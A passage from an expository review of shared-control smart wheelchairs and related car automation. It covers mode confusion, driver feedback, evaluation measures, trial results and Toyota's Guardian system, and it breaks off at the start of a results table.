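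For a driver with tremor, a cap on α with a yes-or-no question seems the best choice. The cap guarantees her some influence without the software having to guess why she deviates, and the question lets her reject the door without steering steadily away from it. Break-away and "none of these" suit drivers whose pushes are reliable, because both withdraw help based on those pushes.

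## When drivers cannot tell which mode the chair is in

A chair can work as designed and still surprise a driver who has lost track of what the software is doing. Aviation psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s. They call it mode confusion, meaning that the operator's idea of the machine no longer matches what the machine does.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe two cases of mode confusion in aircraft. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. They confused two descent modes, and the "3.3" on their display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed at night in poor weather, killing 87 people. In the second case, the captain of an MD-88 set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. An adjustment to the climb rate had switched this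 function off without the captain's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past that height.

The MD-88 case is closer to what happens on a smart wheelchair, because the mode changed as a side effect of something else. *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots* (Lankenau, 2001) gives the example of a cordless phone. You press a button to answer it if it rings in your hand, but if it rings in its cradle, lifting it answers the call, and pressing the button then hangs up.

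### The Bremen chair

Thomas Röfer and Axel Lankenau developed Rolland, the Bremen Autonomous Wheelchair, at the University of Bremen. It is a Meyra powered wheelchair with 27 sonar sensors, a laser scanner and a top speed of 84 cm/s. A safety module stops the chair whenever it would otherwise hit something.

A separate obstacle avoidance function steers. The software projects the path set by the joystick onto a local map. If a doorpost is in the way and the doorway is to its left, the chair goes through when the projected path points left of the post and turns away from the door when it points right. If the driver steers straight at an obstacle, the software treats the approach as deliberate and leaves the steering alone. A small difference in joystick direction can therefore determine whether the chair goes through the doorway, turns away from it or heads for the post.

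The chair switches to obstacle avoidance on its own when something blocks the path, and the designers expected this to cause confusion. A driver who holds the joystick straight ahead during a detour probably won't react the moment it ends, so the chair would continue in the wrong direction. To prevent this, they added a "steer-back" function. As long as the joystick stays where it was, the software treats "straight ahead" as the original direction and turns the chair back. This lets a driver get down a crowded corridor just by holding the joystick forward.

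Steer-back helps drivers who keep their hand still, but it gives them another rule to learn. Moving the joystick cancels steer-back, according to Bredereke's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*. If the chair has swerved 20 degrees to the left and the driver nudges the joystick, then points it straight ahead again, the chair keeps its new heading. At full speed, it drifts another 29 cm to the left every second. The joystick is in the same position as when the chair is about to turn back.

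### Comparing the chair with the driver's beliefs

Bredereke and Lankenau looked for such problems systematically. They wrote one formal model of the chair, based on its source code, and another of what a driver believes about it. The driver's model had four modes: halted, driver control, avoidance and steering back. There is no mode confusion if

chair's behaviour, as the driver perceives it ⊆ behaviour that the driver's model allows

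Behaviour here covers both the sequences of events that can occur and what the chair may refuse to do after each sequence. The chair must never do something the driver thinks is impossible, or fail to do something the driver thinks is certain.

A program called FDR then checked every possible sequence of events. To make this feasible, the researchers reduced the speed range to three values (standstill, slow and fast) and kept only the nearest obstacle on the chair's path. One check still covered about 100,000 states. It produced this sequence:

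| Event | Chair's mode | Mode the driver believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pushes the joystick fully forward and to the right | Driver control | Driver control |
| Chair drives a fast right-hand curve | Driver control | Driver control |
| Driver sees an obstacle on the path, still at a safe distance | Avoidance, because of a second, much closer obstacle that the driver can't see | Driver control |
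| Chair brakes to a standstill | Avoidance | Driver control |

When the chair turns, its rear swings outwards and can hit something behind the driver. Stopping is correct, but the driver sees no reason for it. The two columns differ one step before the driver can notice anything. In other systems the delay can be longer, making it harder for the operator to work out what caused the surprise.

FDR also found two problems new to the researchers. One was that the driver may move the joystick again before feeling the chair respond to the first push, though the researchers did not consider this serious at wheelchair speeds. The other was a false belief that the steering always returned to straight when the chair stopped. A driver can set the steering while the chair is stationary, and may need to do so to get round an obstacle close in front.

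After correcting the driver's mental model, Bredereke and Lankenau proved that no further confusions existed. But the only driver they modelled was Lankenau himself, who had seen the source code, so the analysis could not find the mistakes that beginners make. The corrections also changed only the driver's beliefs, not the chair. A driver who has learned that the chair may stop for an invisible obstacle is no longer confused by the formal definition, but is no better at predicting when it will stop. By the same definition, a driver who believed the chair might do anything at all would never count as confused.

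The method is still useful for finding problems, since a belief that misled one of the chair's developers could easily mislead other people. The university later planned studies with elderly and disabled people to address mode confusion, according to its project page *I3-[SharC]*. In *Modelling User Behaviour While Driving an Intelligent Wheelchair*, Fischer, Hui and colleagues studied people with visual perceptual deficits who drove with a safety assistant.

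### Is a blend easier to learn?

Continuous blending avoids sudden switches, but drivers may still be unable to tell which mode the chair is in. Bredereke and Lankenau count two states as different modes if the chair's later behavior could differ between them in a way that matters for safety. By that definition, a chair whose α varies, such as the CoNav Chair, has very many modes, and nothing marks the change from one to the next.

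α is also hard to work out from the chair's motion. Suppose a driver pushes straight ahead and the chair turns left at 0.2 rad/s. The software may be commanding a turn of 0.4 rad/s with half the control, or 0.8 rad/s with a quarter. The driver could find out by steering 0.2 rad/s further left. The chair's turn rate would increase by 0.10 rad/s in the first case and 0.15 in the second, a difference of about three degrees per second. This works only if α and the software's command stay the same during the test. On CARMEN, α depended on the push itself, and some drivers who tested the chair this way decided it was faulty.

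A blend is therefore probably easier to start driving, because its corrections are gradual, but harder to understand. With a few modes, a driver can learn what each push does in each mode, provided the chair shows which one is active. If it switches without a signal, the driver also has to remember the rules for switching. Limiting how often the chair can switch, as NavChair did, makes this a little easier. None of these wheelchair studies tested this argument by teaching drivers both kinds of control and comparing the results.

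Drivers can at least get used to a chair that changes their direction. Loke and colleagues asked three wheelchair users to rate their comfort from 1 to 7 after each of three driving sessions. With REACT, which deflects the chair, all three ratings rose from 6 to 7 after the first session. Two of the drivers said they understood the assistance better and were starting to change how they drove to make use of it.

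### Lights, screens and speech

Bredereke and Lankenau suggest a light that is on whenever the chair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back, and a display that shows which part of the chair is about to collide. For the driver in the table, the light would show that the software had stepped in, and the display would show why. They did not test either on drivers.

The most careful comparison of signals used a robot arm. For *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 people on a university campus, with an average age of 28. Participants steered the arm with joysticks to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The software guessed which object they wanted and blended its commands with theirs, using an α that rose with its confidence. Everyone tried six conditions in random order. Four of these gave feedback, and those four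 differed only in the information participants received.

| Condition | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Screen marks the predicted object | 24% | 48% |
| Screen marks all objects, with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Voice names the predicted object | 12% | 16% |
| Voice names the likely objects, with confidence scores | 0% | 8% |

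All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the software's prediction was correct, and made the prediction change less often. The software stayed the same, so the improvement came from people steering differently once they knew what it had inferred. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure. Because α depended on confidence, the confidence scores also roughly indicated whether the driver or the software was in control, but adding them to the feedback did not measurably improve cooperation.

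Trust was harder to improve. Only the simple screen display raised it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the sorting task. One participant found the detailed speech so distracting that they couldn't concentrate on the task.

The main result should also apply to wheelchairs that infer a goal, but the preference for screens may not. A wheelchair driver has to watch the route, and some of Belsare and colleagues' participants preferred short spoken messages, which let them keep looking at the objects.

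Some wheelchairs have screens. SmartWheeler's shows a message whenever the chair acts on a spoken command or asks a question. *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* reports that many users read the suggested answers aloud word for word, so they also learn from the screen which phrases the chair understands. Loke and colleagues mounted a tablet on their chair to show whether REACT was on and which way it was steering. The display was particularly useful in one of the two settings they offered, in which a driver's override lasted 30 seconds before REACT switched itself back on. They did not test driving without the tablet, so its effect is unknown. It may not have helped the man with impaired vision much, and REACT's changes of direction seem to have disorientated him.

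### Force and vibration

A driver can also feel what the software is doing. *Powered Wheelchair Navigation Assistance through Kinematically Correct Environmental Haptic Feedback*, by Vander Poorten, Demeester and colleagues, criticizes most shared-control chairs because drivers learn of the software's decisions only after the chair has moved. The researchers' joystick has motors that push back against the hand, so the driver feels resistance while still choosing a direction.

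The software considers 144 joystick directions, each of which would take the chair along a circular path. It calculates the time t until the chair would hit something on each path, and sets the joystick's stiffness in that direction to

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min)·(t_max − t)/(t_max − t_min)

The joystick has minimum stiffness in directions that are clear for longer than t_max, and maximum stiffness in directions blocked sooner than t_min. Suppose the stiffness ranges from 0.5 to 4 newtons per centimetre, t_min is 1 second and t_max is 5 seconds. A direction that is clear for 4 seconds then has a stiffness of 1.4 N/cm, and one clear for 2 seconds has 3.1 N/cm. Ignoring a small neutral zone at the centre, the driver needs about 4 newtons to push the joystick 3 cm in the first direction and 9 newtons in the second. In one setting the joystick only resists, while in another it also nudges the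 hand sideways towards clearer paths.

Drivers can overrule the joystick by pushing harder, if they are strong enough. Its motors can produce up to 40 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kg, and many wheelchair users tire easily. The published test was a feasibility check in which one user drove between cardboard boxes. *Design of a haptic guidance solution for assisted power wheelchair navigation* reports significantly fewer collisions with similar force feedback, but its pilot study had only four able-bodied drivers.

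*A prototype power assist wheelchair that provides for obstacle detection and avoidance* (Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues, 2005) describes a manual chair with motorised hubs that signals the driver through the wheels. The wheels become harder to turn as an obstacle gets closer, which suits people who cannot see a light or a screen. Four blindfolded volunteers and one blind person tried the chair.

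Vibration cues require no strength from the driver. Loke and colleagues cite work in which vibrating armbands cut collisions by 49 percent compared with driving without such cues, and most participants preferred to have them. But the driver did all the steering, so the armbands gave navigation cues and never had to show whether the driver or the software was in control.

Combining signals may help too. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) notes that forces convey immediate corrections well because people respond to them by reflex. It cites one study in which people accepted help more readily through forces and a visual display together than through forces alone.

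### Drivers who cannot use more signals

Every extra signal also takes attention, and some drivers have little to spare. How and colleagues cite an estimate that about 65 percent of older adults in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments, which can affect attention, memory and planning. If detailed speech could distract healthy adults in their twenties, it would probably distract these drivers more. A mode light works only if the driver notices it and remembers what it means.

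A review of earlier chairs by How and colleagues describes one from the University of Zaragoza that let drivers choose among directions on a touch screen. Four students with cerebral palsy tested it, and those with more severe cognitive impairments were slower and less proficient with the interface.

The researchers' own chair gives few signals. It stays silent until an obstacle has stopped it for about two seconds, then suggests a direction, such as "try turning left", and repeats the prompt every five seconds if the chair does not move. Two older adults with cognitive impairments completed the trial. With the system on, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they did not finish the course any faster. The trial shows that such drivers can cope with a few well-timed prompts, but not how much the prompts contributed, because the chair's automatic stopping was on at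 the same time. The software suggests the side with more free space, which may not be where the driver wants to go.

For drivers like these, simplifying the chair may work better than explaining it. Bredereke and Lankenau cite advice from cockpit research to reduce the number and complexity of modes where possible. Simplifying modes puts no extra load on the driver's attention or memory, but it can remove useful help. NavChair, for example, would have been easier to understand without its door passage mode, but worse at getting through doors.

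## How the chairs are tested and which drivers benefit

A mode that helps at doorways may also confuse the driver, and only driving tests can show whether it is worth having. In most tests, people drive a short course with and without help, and the researchers' conclusions depend heavily on what they measure.

### What the measures miss

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
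| Collisions | Contacts with walls, furniture or people | Near misses, and places the chair would not let the driver reach |
| Completion time | How quickly the driver finishes | Why the driver was slow |
| Path length | Detours and wandering | Risk, since a dangerous short cut scores well |
| Clearance | Distance kept from obstacles | Whether the driver wanted to be close, as at a desk |
| Joystick activity | How often or how long the driver steers | Whether the driver has less work or just less influence |
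| Disagreement | Angle between the driver's command and the software's or the executed one | Which of the two was right |
| Secondary task | Attention left over from driving | How each person divides effort between the tasks |
| NASA-TLX | The driver's own rating of workload | How well the person actually drove |
| Satisfaction | The driver's opinion of the chair | Problems that appear only after weeks of use |

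Studies count collisions differently. In SWADAPT1, Leblong and colleagues counted any contact with the circuit's walls that both observers agreed on. In another study, How and colleagues counted only collisions within their camera's field of view, which left out scrapes along the side of the chair. They covered those with another measure, the share of movements that a driver finished without any collision.

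The CoNav results show why one measure is not enough to compare driving modes. Autonomous driving was about as good as shared control on time and path length, but it caused 158 collisions. Xu and colleagues also measured smoothness by adding up every change of heading along the route. Manual driving had the lowest total, at 11.2 radians, compared with 12.9 for shared control and 13.5 for autonomous driving, but these differences were not significant.

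The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. How and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 20 for each and added up the ratings. A chair that lowers effort by five points and raises frustration by five leaves the total unchanged, so the separate ratings are more informative than the sum.

### The Wheelchair Skills Test and joystick recordings

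Clinicians already have standard tests for ordinary powered chairs. Sorrento, Archambault and colleagues (2011) used a 32-task version of the Wheelchair Skills Test in *Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks*. Some tasks concern the equipment, such as charging the batteries, and others involve driving, such as reversing or getting through a hinged door. A trained evaluator marks each task pass or fail for both performance and safety. Two related tests, the Power-Mobility Indoor Driving Assessment and the Power-Mobility Community Driving Assessment, also rely on an observer.

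Sorrento and colleagues examined whether joystick recordings could add to the observer's judgement. They compared 10 experienced wheelchair users with 13 people without disabilities who had never driven a powered chair. On easy tasks, such as a right-angle turn while driving forward, the two groups made similar numbers of joystick movements. In tight spaces, the experts needed far fewer. They averaged 2.1 movements to turn round on the spot, compared with 9.7 for the novices. To move the chair sideways across a confined space, the experts needed 3.8 movements and 11.5 s, while the novices needed 14.3 movements and 22.6 s.

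The number of joystick movements did not distinguish the groups on the hinged-door task, probably because many of the experts had trouble reaching for the handle. The count can therefore indicate skill with the joystick, but not how hard the whole task is for someone. It also goes up only when the joystick leaves its rest position, so a driver who holds it forward while constantly weaving from side to side is counted as making one movement, and tremor could easily go unnoticed.

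A low count is even harder to interpret under shared control, because the driver may have become more skilful or the software may be doing the steering.

No standard test covers how driver and software share control. How and colleagues note that a group at McGill University proposed the Wheelchair Skills Test as a standard for intelligent wheelchairs, and *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* describes its use with SmartWheeler. Leblong and colleagues report that SmartWheeler's help cut collisions by more than 60 percent among 17 people tested with a version adapted for robotic chairs. But pass-or-fail scores are coarse, and in SWADAPT1 skills scores did not change significantly even on the circuit where collisions fell by two thirds. How and colleagues also note that there was no standard way to test a chair's response to moving obstacles.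 Clinicians developed these tests for ordinary chairs, so none has a task in which the software steers towards the wrong place.

Home-made courses fill the gap, but Leblong and colleagues complain that most publications describe them too vaguely for anyone to rebuild them.

### The SmartChair experiment

The largest of these comparisons took place at the University of Pennsylvania. Parikh, Grassi and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Human Inputs with Autonomous Behaviors on an Intelligent Wheelchair Platform*, recruited 50 people to drive SmartChair, which has a laser scanner, cameras and a projector that displays a menu on the lap tray. They discarded the first five data sets because they clarified the instructions afterward, and two more because the questionnaires were incomplete, which left 43. They could not test the chair with disabled drivers because it was large and hard to transport.

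Everyone drove in three modes, in random order. In autonomous mode, the person chose a destination and the chair drove there. In manual mode, the person steered, but obstacle avoidance stayed on for safety. In shared mode, the chair drove towards the chosen destination and the person could use the joystick at any time.

In this experiment's shared mode, the planner gave every point on the map a value φ that decreased towards the destination, as height does towards the bottom of a valley. If the driver's command lowered φ and avoided obstacles, the chair followed it unchanged. The software altered commands that did not lower φ. Any direction less than 90 degrees from the steepest descent lowers φ, so the driver had a wide choice of directions.

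The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then tested each mode in two similar rooms. While driving, they answered simple arithmetic questions aloud and tried to pick up an object near the route if they could reach it.

The shared mode was the slowest, averaging 78.1 s per run, compared with 70.5 s for manual and 68.5 s for autonomous driving. Shared driving took about 11 percent longer than manual, a significant difference. But people moved the joystick only 14 times a minute in shared mode, compared with 32 in manual mode, or roughly 18 times per run instead of 38. In shared mode, they steered for about 40 percent of the time and let the chair drive for the rest.

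Sixty percent of people thought manual driving took more effort than shared driving, yet slightly more than half found shared driving more frustrating than manual. Autonomous driving frustrated people most, partly because its path made the object very hard to reach. It also left them the most attention for arithmetic, with 70 percent giving their highest number of correct answers per minute in that mode. The arithmetic comparison between manual and shared driving was inconclusive.

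Parikh and colleagues list collisions among their measures but give no counts, so the experiment can't show whether the shared mode was safer. But obstacle avoidance was on in every mode, unlike in the Imperial experiment, so the difference between manual and shared driving shows the effect of adding a planner. The planner halved the joystick work and added about eight seconds.

### Older adults with cognitive impairment

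The Toronto chair, which stops at obstacles and then suggests a direction aloud, had a much smaller trial. How and colleagues enrolled five residents of a long-term care institution. Three withdrew because of scheduling, lack of interest or an unrelated health problem. Of the other two, the 69-year-old scored 25 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, which indicates mild cognitive impairment, and the 62-year-old scored 13, which indicates moderate impairment. Each drove an obstacle course once a day, for five days without the system and five days with it.

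The 69-year-old completed one of ten right turns without a collision when driving unaided and all ten with the system on, but collision-free left turns fell from eight to seven out of ten. The 62-year-old improved from seven to ten collision-free runs out of ten on straight stretches but took longer with the system on. The 69-year-old followed 76 percent of the correct spoken prompts, and the 62-year-old followed 56 percent.

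How and colleagues randomised the order of the two phases, but both participants who finished drove without the system first. Practice could therefore explain part of the improvement, though it is less likely to explain the abrupt drop in the 69-year-old's collisions when the system came on. Each participant also had one particularly bad day without the system, which can change the average of a five-day phase substantially.

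A related trial in a long-term care facility had more complete data. In *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Viswanathan, Little and colleagues tested a chair that blocks movement towards obstacles and gives spoken directions to a destination. It estimates from the driver's behaviour whether they need a prompt. Six residents drove through a maze of Styrofoam boards to a stop sign, eight times with the system and eight without. Half started with the system on. The chair's top speed was 0.25 m/s.

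| Resident's age and cognitive score | Frontal collisions in 8 runs, without / with | Mean route, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| 97, score 15 | 64 / 11 | 18.2 m / 11.3 m |
| 71, score 19 | 9 / 0 | 11.3 m / 11.3 m |
| 66, score 15 | 1 / 0 | 13.9 m / 11.3 m |
| 86, score 15 | 2 / 1 | 11.7 m / 11.3 m |
| 91, score 25 | 4 / 1 | 18.9 m / 11.9 m |
| 80, score 19 | 25 / 2 | 11.3 m / 11.3 m |

All six drivers had fewer collisions when they used the system. If it had no effect and each person were equally likely to do better or worse, all six would improve only once in 64 times. But the 97-year-old, who also had a severe visual impairment, and the 80-year-old account for 76 of the 90 collisions avoided. The soft obstacles may also have made people less careful than they would be in a real corridor, which would exaggerate the benefit.

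The cognitive score poorly predicted what help a resident needed. The 91-year-old had the highest score and handled obstacles well, but she forgot the route and took the longest detours. The 80-year-old always took the shortest route but hit obstacles on the way. A single setting for "cognitive impairment" would give each of them help she didn't need.

Viswanathan and colleagues do not report times, but they say that stopping confused some residents and made some runs longer. The 66-year-old complained that "it's not going where I'm telling it to go". Wrong spoken directions caused less trouble. One prompt seemed to guide the 97-year-old towards an obstacle hidden from the camera, but she said "no sense!" and ignored it. A wrong prompt leaves the driver's command unchanged, but when the software blends a wrong command with the driver's, the error affects how the chair moves.

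### Do skilled drivers lose out?

The NavChair team had the impression that the software's help improved the driving of people who had difficulty and slowed down those who did not. These nine comparisons partly test that impression. A dash means the comparison used other measures.

| Study | Participants | Interface | Comparison | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavChair, slalom | 1 able-bodied driver | Joystick | No help / general avoidance | – | 7.1 / 9.4 s |
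| CARMEN, model flat | 3 computer models of in-patients | Emulated joystick | No help / help | – | 108–147 / 59–69 s |
| SWADAPT1, hardest circuit (Leblong and colleagues) | 23 experienced wheelchair users | Joystick | Module off / on | 2.0 / 0.65 per driver | 173.5 / 178.8 s |
| Imperial chair (Carlson and Demiris) | 21 able-bodied, distracted | Joystick | No help / help | 16 drivers collided / 1 collision | 32.6 / 36.3 s |
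| University College London simulator | 10 able-bodied | Sip-and-puff switch | No help / linear / probabilistic | 29.0 / 9.4 / 5.4 per run | No significant change |
| CoNav Chair (Xu and colleagues) | 21 able-bodied | Joystick | Manual / shared | 27 / 18 in 42 runs | 92.1 / 72.5 s |
| SmartChair (Parikh and colleagues) | 43 without disabilities | Joystick | Safeguard only / shared | Not published | 70.5 / 78.1 s |
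| Toronto (How and colleagues) | 2 with cognitive impairment | Joystick | System off / on | Fewer with system | One unchanged, one slower |
| NOAH (Viswanathan and colleagues) | 6 with cognitive impairment | Joystick | System off / on | 105 / 15 in 48 runs | Not published |

People who collide often do seem to gain more, as in the NOAH trial. Part of this is unavoidable, because a driver without collisions can't have fewer, and part is due to chance. On the hardest SWADAPT1 circuit, the six drivers with the most unaided collisions went from 33 in total to 2 with the module on, while the nine drivers with none went from 0 to 6. If the same people had driven the circuit twice without help, those who did badly the first time would also have tended to improve, and some of the lucky ones would have got worse. Chance does not explain why the total for all 23 drivers fell from 46 to 15, but it exaggerates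 the contrast between good and bad drivers. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure skill in a separate session beforehand.

The other half of the claim, that help slows skilled drivers, is too narrow, because the Toronto participant with moderate impairment was also slower with help. How and colleagues also describe tests of Hephaestus, an earlier chair that steered around obstacles or stopped. Runs took longer with its help, and it did not prevent every collision, yet the drivers with disabilities preferred it to no help. The able-bodied novices in the CoNav Chair, however, got faster with help. Skill seems to have less effect on whether help slows a driver than on whether the help is worth the delay.

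*Increasing robotic wheelchair safety with collaborative control* concludes that shared control can help skilled drivers when they are distracted, based on tests in which they played a reaction game while driving the Imperial chair. The SmartChair experiment, which used arithmetic as the distraction, showed no such clear advantage for shared over manual driving, perhaps because SmartChair's manual mode already had obstacle avoidance.

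### Three causes of slowness

Completion time is path length divided by average speed, so a run can take longer because the path is longer, the chair is slower, or both. On the NavChair slalom, runs took 32 percent longer with help from the software, mainly because average speed fell by a fifth. The published times and speeds imply that the path was only about 6 percent longer, at about 5.7 m with help and 5.4 m without it.

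Speed limits near obstacles are one likely cause. If so, a log of the run would show the chair following the driver's direction but moving slower than requested when an obstacle was close. Better sensors or brakes could allow a higher limit.

Wide clearances are another cause, but they add little distance. Suppose an obstacle stands halfway along a 5 m route, and the chair swings out 0.9 m to pass it instead of 0.6 m. If the chair drives two straight segments, the path grows from 5.14 to 5.31 m, which adds 0.3 s at 0.6 m/s. The delay is much longer if the wider margin closes off a gap and the driver has to reverse or find another way.

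Narrow clearances can also slow the chair. Parikh and colleagues noticed that SmartChair's planner took people closer to obstacles than they would have gone themselves. Near those obstacles, people tended to take over, drove more slowly than in manual mode and triggered obstacle avoidance more often. In manual mode, many people stayed far enough away that they never entered the zone where the chair slowed down.

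In a conflict over direction, the driver's direction is clear of obstacles, but the chair turns elsewhere or slows because the software is heading for another place. Raising the speed limit would not help this driver and might take her towards the wrong place faster. Because an average completion time combines all three causes, researchers need to record the driver's command, the software's command, the executed command and the distances to obstacles to tell them apart.

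### What the samples can and cannot show

Five of the nine comparisons used drivers without disabilities, and a sixth used computer models. Such stand-ins are common. In *Usability Evaluation of the SmartWheeler through Qualitative and Quantitative Studies*, Panchea, Todam Nguepnang and colleagues (2022) had novices who do not use intelligent wheelchairs rate one, and Leblong and colleagues mention a test with 19 blindfolded sighted people. Stand-ins make a first test safer, but a blindfolded sighted person has not had years to learn to get around without sight. Able-bodied drivers also give the software steadier joystick signals, which should make their goals easier to infer.

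The settings are easier too. In a simulator, a collision does not hurt and the driver cannot feel the chair turn. The shortest route through the NOAH maze was 11.3 m, and an Imperial lap took about half a minute. Such short drives can't show whether people tire or stop watching for obstacles after a month. In the CoNav Chair tests, and for both people who finished the Toronto trial, the drives with help came last, so practice could have made the help look more effective than it was.

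Small samples are weakest on rare events. Suppose a chair has no collisions in n independent runs. The highest collision rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A chair that completes 21 runs without a collision could still have a collision rate as high as 13 percent, or about one run in eight, at 95 percent confidence. This upper bound rises to about 21 percent for the Imperial chair's 21 assisted laps if the collision involving its broken castor counts. Researchers would need 299 runs without a collision to lower the bound to 1 percent.

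In a bench test, How and colleagues drove their chair at 0.16 m/s towards a wall, a walker, a cane, a standing person and a moving person, 20 times each. The system detected the obstacle in all 100 runs, which puts the upper limit for missed obstacles at 3 percent. This limit applies only to those five situations, at that speed and under that lighting.

Repeated runs by the same person also add less information than runs by new people, but the formula would count each run as a separate driver. The 48 assisted runs in the NOAH trial came from six residents, one of whom had 11 of the 15 collisions.

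Small samples can also make a real benefit hard to detect. The drop from 27 to 18 collisions in the CoNav Chair was not significant, but Xu and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes that all the runs come from different people. A test that compared each person's own runs would have been more sensitive. The result is weak evidence either way about whether shared control prevents collisions.

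### A test with the wrong goal

Researchers have deliberately given robot arms the wrong goal, but none of the nine wheelchair comparisons did this. The SmartChair experiment came closest, since the object lay off the planned route, but Parikh and colleagues do not report how many people reached it in each mode. A direct test could work like this:

1. Recruit wheelchair users with a wide range of skill, including people with tremor and people who use a head array or sip-and-puff switch. Measure their unaided driving in a separate session, with the Wheelchair Skills Test where it is safe.
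2. Build a room with soft walls, two doors and a desk. Let everyone practise until their times level off.
3. Before each run, show the driver a card with the destination. The software does not receive this information.
4. Compare a safeguard alone with the same safeguard plus goal-based help, in random order. Any difference then comes from the help towards a goal.
5. In most of the assisted runs, let the software infer the goal normally. In a random quarter, fix its goal at the wrong door or remove the desk from its list. In a few others, change the card halfway.
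6. Tell drivers beforehand that the software will sometimes be wrong, but not when. Keep the speed low and give an observer a stop switch.
7. Record how far the chair travels towards the wrong place, how long the driver takes to get it back on course, how hard she has to push, and whether she collides, uses the override or gives up. Afterwards, ask where she thought the chair was going.

The number of people matters more than the number of runs. If 59 drivers each faced one wrong goal and none got stuck, the researchers could estimate that no more than 5 percent of similar drivers would get stuck. To make the same estimate for a particular group, such as switch users, they would need 59 drivers from that group.

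The results would also show how often the software can be wrong before its help stops being worthwhile. Let G be the time that correct help saves on each approach, L the time that wrong help costs, and q the share of approaches on which the software has the wrong goal. On average, help saves time if

(1 − q)·G > q·L, or q < G/(G + L)

If correct help saves 4 s and wrong help adds 12 s, the software can be wrong on up to a quarter of approaches without slowing the driver overall. For a driver with a weak push who loses 36 s each time the software is wrong, the limit is one in ten.

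## Guardian and chauffeur automation in cars

Carmakers also have to weigh the benefits of automated help against the harm its mistakes can cause, and both are far greater at car speeds than at wheelchair speeds. Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research company in Silicon Valley, distinguishes two kinds of automation. A chauffeur system drives the whole trip, and the people in the car are passengers. A guardian system shares control with a human driver, stepping in or blending its command with the driver's when a crash threatens.

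### How Guardian is meant to work

In a white paper on automated driving, Toyota (2020) describes Chauffeur as a system for people who cannot or do not want to drive, for example because of age or infirmity. Guardian is for people who already drive, and it uses what Toyota calls blended envelope control. The envelope is the range of motions that the software classifies as safe at that moment.

The idea comes from fighter jets, whose pilots move a stick while a computer translates their commands and keeps the aircraft within a safe envelope. Toyota Research Institute (2019) considers this much harder in a car, because the envelope depends on what everything around the car might do next as well as on how the car handles. In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt says that drivers feel fully in control most of the time, and the software starts nudging them back as they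 approach the edge of the envelope. Toyota gives no formula, but in a linear blend α would be zero in the middle of the envelope and rise towards the edge.

Guardian can also steer, change lanes and accelerate. A person was driving one of the institute's test cars when it recorded a three-car crash on a Californian motorway. Engineers re-created the crash on a test track with a soft dummy car, and Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way.

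Toyota expects Guardian to save lives sooner than a chauffeur system, for several reasons. A chauffeur system must correctly interpret situations such as a police officer waving a car to a stop at a green light. If a person has to supervise it instead, their attention fades. Toyota also thinks society may expect a chauffeur system to be significantly safer than an average driver, but might judge a guardian system by whether it does "no harm" on average. That standard is weak for individual drivers, because a system can meet it and still harm some of them.

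### What Toyota has built and sold

The institute demonstrated both systems on a closed course in 2017, according to *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur*. In 2019, Automotive Fleet reported that Toyota planned to bring Guardian to public roads early in the 2020s. MIT's later *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes the institute as still refining Guardian. In the version shown there, Guardian takes over from a driver who has fallen asleep, then offers control back once the driver is alert.

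Some cars on sale have simple guardian functions. In its white paper, Toyota counts automatic emergency braking and lane departure alerts as a modest level of Guardian capability. In an overview of its current safety package, Toyota (2026) lists emergency braking, a slight steering force when the car drifts out of its lane, and gentle braking or steering in some other situations. It does not list the full blended control that Pratt described.

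Chauffeur is not yet available in Toyota's private cars either. Toyota has launched the e-Palette, an electric minibus, in Japan and plans to let it drive itself under defined conditions by fiscal 2027, according to Automotive World. News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* reports that, from 2028, the company plans to sell passenger cars that need almost no manual driving. The driver will stay responsible, and a separate layer of software will block unexpected behaviour by the neural network, according to TNW's *Toyota’s FSD-like system arrives in 2028, but the driver stays liable*. This layer's role is similar to the one Pratt proposed for Guardian, which would check a chauffeur system instead of a human driver.

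### Evading a motorcycle

Toyota's accounts of Guardian describe demonstrations rather than controlled comparisons. Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, tested similar help in a driving simulator at Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre. They recruited 24 people aged 22 to 59, most of them experienced drivers.

The participants drove at 90 km/h on a road with one lane in each direction. On each drive they met eleven oncoming vehicles, and five times a motorcycle pulled out from behind one of them into the driver's lane. When the software predicted a collision, it switched to a path along the right-hand edge of the lane, and a motor turned the steering wheel to follow it.

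The researchers limited the motor's turning force (torque) to 3 newton metres (N·m) for gentle help, 6 for intermediate and 12 for aggressive. Suppose a startled driver pulls the wheel the wrong way with 5 N·m while the motor resists at its limit. With gentle help, the driver overpowers the motor by 2 N·m. With intermediate help, the motor overpowers the driver by 1 N·m, but the driver can overcome it by pulling slightly harder. With aggressive help, the motor overpowers the driver by 7 N·m.

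Each person drove with all three settings, both while watching the road and while solving picture puzzles on a touchscreen with the right hand. The left hand stayed on the wheel. These are the outcomes for 651 motorcycles:

| Help and driver's state | Crash | Passed within 20 cm | Left the road | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
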